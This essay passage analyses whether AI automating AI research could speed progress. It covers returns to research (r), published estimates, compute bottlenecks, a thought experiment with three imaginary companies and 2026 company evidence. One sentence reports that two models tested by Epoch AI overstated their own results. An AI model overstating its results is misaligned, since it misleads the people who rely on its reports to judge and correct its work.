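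Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's argument for his proportionality thesis. Chalmers observed that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it gives no reason to expect the same returns after many generations of improvement. Turing also had contemporaries who were more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

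Bostrom calculates the speed of AI progress by dividing the effort that goes into improving AI by "recalcitrance", his term for how hard the next improvement is. He suggests that recalcitrance might stay low because, for example, an AI could learn from a much larger library. Thorstad accepts that this would help but sees no reason to expect a long series of equally large gains. This criticism is convincing because Bostrom's examples show that AI could improve quickly for a while, but not how long that would last.

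### How steep is too steep?

Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Quality here means the useful work the software does with a given amount of computing, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose these AI researchers do all the research, so that research effort is proportional to quality.

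Each doubling of quality requires 1/*r* doublings of total research, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI also does research twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling's length compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
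|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.4 years |
| 3.0 | 0.63 times | 2.7 years |

Progress keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and keeps slowing down if it is below 1. Naam's square rule, with each AI building on earlier work, corresponds to an *r* of 0.5.

"Diminishing returns" can describe values of *r* above or below the threshold of 1. Even when *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before, so ideas are getting harder to find. Progress still speeds up because the AI's ability has doubled. It slows only when *r* is below 1, meaning each added hour of research raises quality by less than the one before.

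Moore's law is Thorstad's example of ideas getting harder to find, but its *r* is well above the threshold. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort increased 18-fold, or just over four doublings, which gives an *r* of about 5. Chips still didn't set off an explosion, because they weren't doing the research and every new generation needed a new factory. Thorstad also cites many forecasters who think Moore's law has ended or will end this decade, so a high *r* may not last.

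When *r* stays above 1, the doubling times shrink toward zero, as in the speed explosion. If *r* is 1.5, they add up to less than five years, after which quality would be infinite. Ord argues that this can't happen if each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time. An AI might take only seconds to rewrite another AI's instructions and tools, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

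A minimum time per doubling makes little difference to the early stages. Suppose *r* is 1.5, but no doubling can take less than three months. The seventh doubling is the first to reach that limit. Ten doublings then take 4.6 years instead of 4.4, and afterward quality grows at a steady 16-fold a year. Ord expects something like this, with progress speeding up as AI takes over from people, continuing at a fast but steady rate for a while, and finally leveling off.

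### Current estimates of *r*

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the main published estimates, which come from Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Tadepalli's own calculation. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each central estimate.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of *r* | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
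|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 times |

Most of the central values are above 1, but all but one of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Even the estimate for chess, Felten's example, is too uncertain to rule out acceleration. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers have only very imperfect measures of the inputs and outputs of AI research.

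Tadepalli's calculation divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more, which accounts for much of the uncertainty.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth a year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
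| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| The same, counting only improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The bottom row comes from a study of improvements between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain it measured came from new methods that save more computing as models get larger. Such methods would help an AI improving itself on a fixed number of chips less than they helped companies that were buying more chips every year. With an *r* of 0.1, each doubling would take hundreds of times as long as the one before, so the feedback loop would stall almost immediately.

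An *r* above 1 doesn't determine how far progress would go before it slowed down. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that AI research by AI would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. These percentages are best read as informed opinions. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objects that half the inputs to a key estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worries that readers will mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

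### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The formula for *r* treats doubling the quality of software as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Tadepalli objects that this lets more researchers substitute for more capable ones. It implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

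Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. These definitions differ slightly from everyday usage, because an AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient rather than more capable.

Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, an AI company gets more and more work done on the automated tasks but still has to wait for people to do the rest, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each, and both returns have to be above 1.

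Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate capability growth, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. In Tadepalli's data, most research time goes to fairly short tasks, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people. After subtracting the growth that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

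Efficiency, with a return of 1.07, is the more likely obstacle. It had the lower return in 80% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the return to capability was above 1 in 37%, only the return to efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove more uncertainty about the result than knowing all the other inputs together.

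The estimate for capability may be too high, because research also includes work that is less tidy than METR's tasks, such as choosing a problem and deciding whether a result is believable. If a small share of the work doesn't become easier to automate as horizons grow, the need for people to do it could slow progress for much longer than the calculation implies. But progress could also be faster than the model implies. The model would count an AI that was much better than any person at choosing experiments only as an efficient worker on that task, although its choices could make all the other work more productive.

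### Computing for experiments

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing that AI researchers need for experiments, as the paper acknowledges, though it includes the computing that runs the researchers themselves. A company that added a million AI researchers but no new chips might find most of them waiting for computing time to run their experiments.

How much a shortage of computing would slow AI research depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can make up for scarce computing with more researchers, who might design better experiments or run smaller ones. If it is below 1, scarce computing limits progress even when the company adds researchers. Whitfill and Wu show that in this second case, with computing fixed, a software explosion would require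 ideas to become easier to find as AI improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

They tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes.

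Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the data. The first compares the amount of computing with the number of staff and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing led companies to use about 2.6% more computing per employee. The second counts experiments at close to the size of the company's best models, so each experiment needs more computing as those models grow. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

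Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for each company's research computing, so they used a news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was always a third of the computing used for training. In the second model, that assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, whatever the companies actually did. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

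The theoretical difference between the models is more informative than the numbers. If results from small experiments usually hold for large AI models, researchers can learn a lot with little computing power. But if they have to test each idea at full size, experiments will need more computing power as AI improves.

Counting computing as an input would also lower the estimates of *r*. If computing for experiments grew fourfold a year and mattered as much as staff, total research input grew about threefold a year, and Tadepalli's central estimate falls from 1.07 to 0.82. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips doesn't, so doubling the researchers produces only 41% more research. Each doubling of quality would then take about 1.65 times as long as the one before. The fourfold growth and equal importance are assumptions, but the example shows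 that a fixed supply of computing could make progress slow down instead of speed up.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment instead of estimating *r*. They ask readers to imagine three AI companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by an H100, a type of AI chip.

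| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a leading company | A mixture, including some of the best | All among the world's best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. NormalCorp would look about as slow to them as SlowCorp looks to us.

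Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of progress, which would make NormalCorp at least ten times as productive as SlowCorp. If so, AutomatedCorp should also be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Someone who thinks automated researchers would hardly speed up progress, because computing power is the limit, should also think that a company with a week and a few hundred ordinary researchers would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

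Greenblatt and Lifland consider several ways the two steps might differ. They made SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger, to allow for a parallelization exponent that falls from 0.7 in the first step to 0.3 in the second. A week may also be too short to start any serious project, while 50 years isn't much better than one year for that purpose. And losing its few best researchers may hurt a company more than raising everyone else to their level would help it.

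They also consider whether companies already have about the right balance of staff and computing. They compare this to a wheat farm, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much wouldn't help. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computing it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. To argue that today's researchers have no special position, they imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. Aliens considering the jump to AutomatedCorp face much the same question as we do when we compare SlowCorp with NormalCorp. Unless we have evidence that returns to thinking drop sharply at the human level, we should expect the two jumps to be similar.

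Their guesses already include strongly diminishing returns. With the exponents above, and ignoring differences in ability, each step increases the effective amount of work about 155-fold. A tenfold gain in progress is slightly less than the square root of that. The thought experiment therefore shows that a large speed-up doesn't require proportional returns, though it isn't evidence that returns actually follow a square-root curve.

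One objection is that SlowCorp would do better with research methods suited to it, but nobody has developed methods for a company with 625,000 chips per employee and a week to use them. If AI research had always had few people and plenty of computing, researchers would probably have automated routine experiments earlier and found ways to train models in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps by much less than tenfold. AutomatedCorp has only one chip per researcher, so it would need methods that take a lot of thought and very little computing. Unlike SlowCorp, it would have 50 years to find them.

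### What AI companies saw in 2026

Some of these disagreements are about returns, meaning how much better AI becomes with more research. The dispute between Naam, Felten and Yudkowsky is mostly about returns, as are the differences between estimates of *r*. Other disagreements are about bottlenecks, meaning whether the need for computing, human work or training time would keep better AI from producing more research. Whitfill and Wu's two models and the three imaginary companies concern bottlenecks, while Thorstad argues from both. Evidence from AI companies can inform both questions, but it often doesn't separate the effects of returns from those of bottlenecks.

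Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which suggests that the need for human work was limiting progress. But the steady rate could also mean that AI was adding a lot of research while improvements were becoming harder to find.

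A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Both statements may be true if AI's contribution was large but only offset rising difficulty, or if it grew after the period the report covered. Executives also have reasons to emphasize their products' successes, so the measured index is better evidence than the interview.

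In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the method was not new to them. Since the models could run experiments, the main limit was their ability to invent. In TasteVal, by contrast, the best model used computing power more efficiently than human experts, on tasks where every experiment got a quick score. AI research includes both kinds of work, so AI could speed up much of it and still depend on people for the most important ideas.

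In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had driven recent growth in AI capabilities more than increases in computing had. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. Anyone who did so would have attributed too much progress to computing and too little to software, so some estimates of *r* may be too low. But Kaplan also called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If companies needed ever more computing to discover better algorithms, rapid algorithmic progress wouldn't show that AI could keep improving algorithms on a fixed number of chips.

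The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to overcome the bottlenecks soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. That estimate is hard to compare with Google DeepMind's report, because the companies may differ in how well they use AI and how they measure progress.

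Experiments inside a company could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose some researchers got much more AI help but no extra computing power, while others got extra computing power. If only the second group made much more progress, computing power would be the bottleneck. If both groups made much more progress at first and then slowed down, improvements would probably be getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other.
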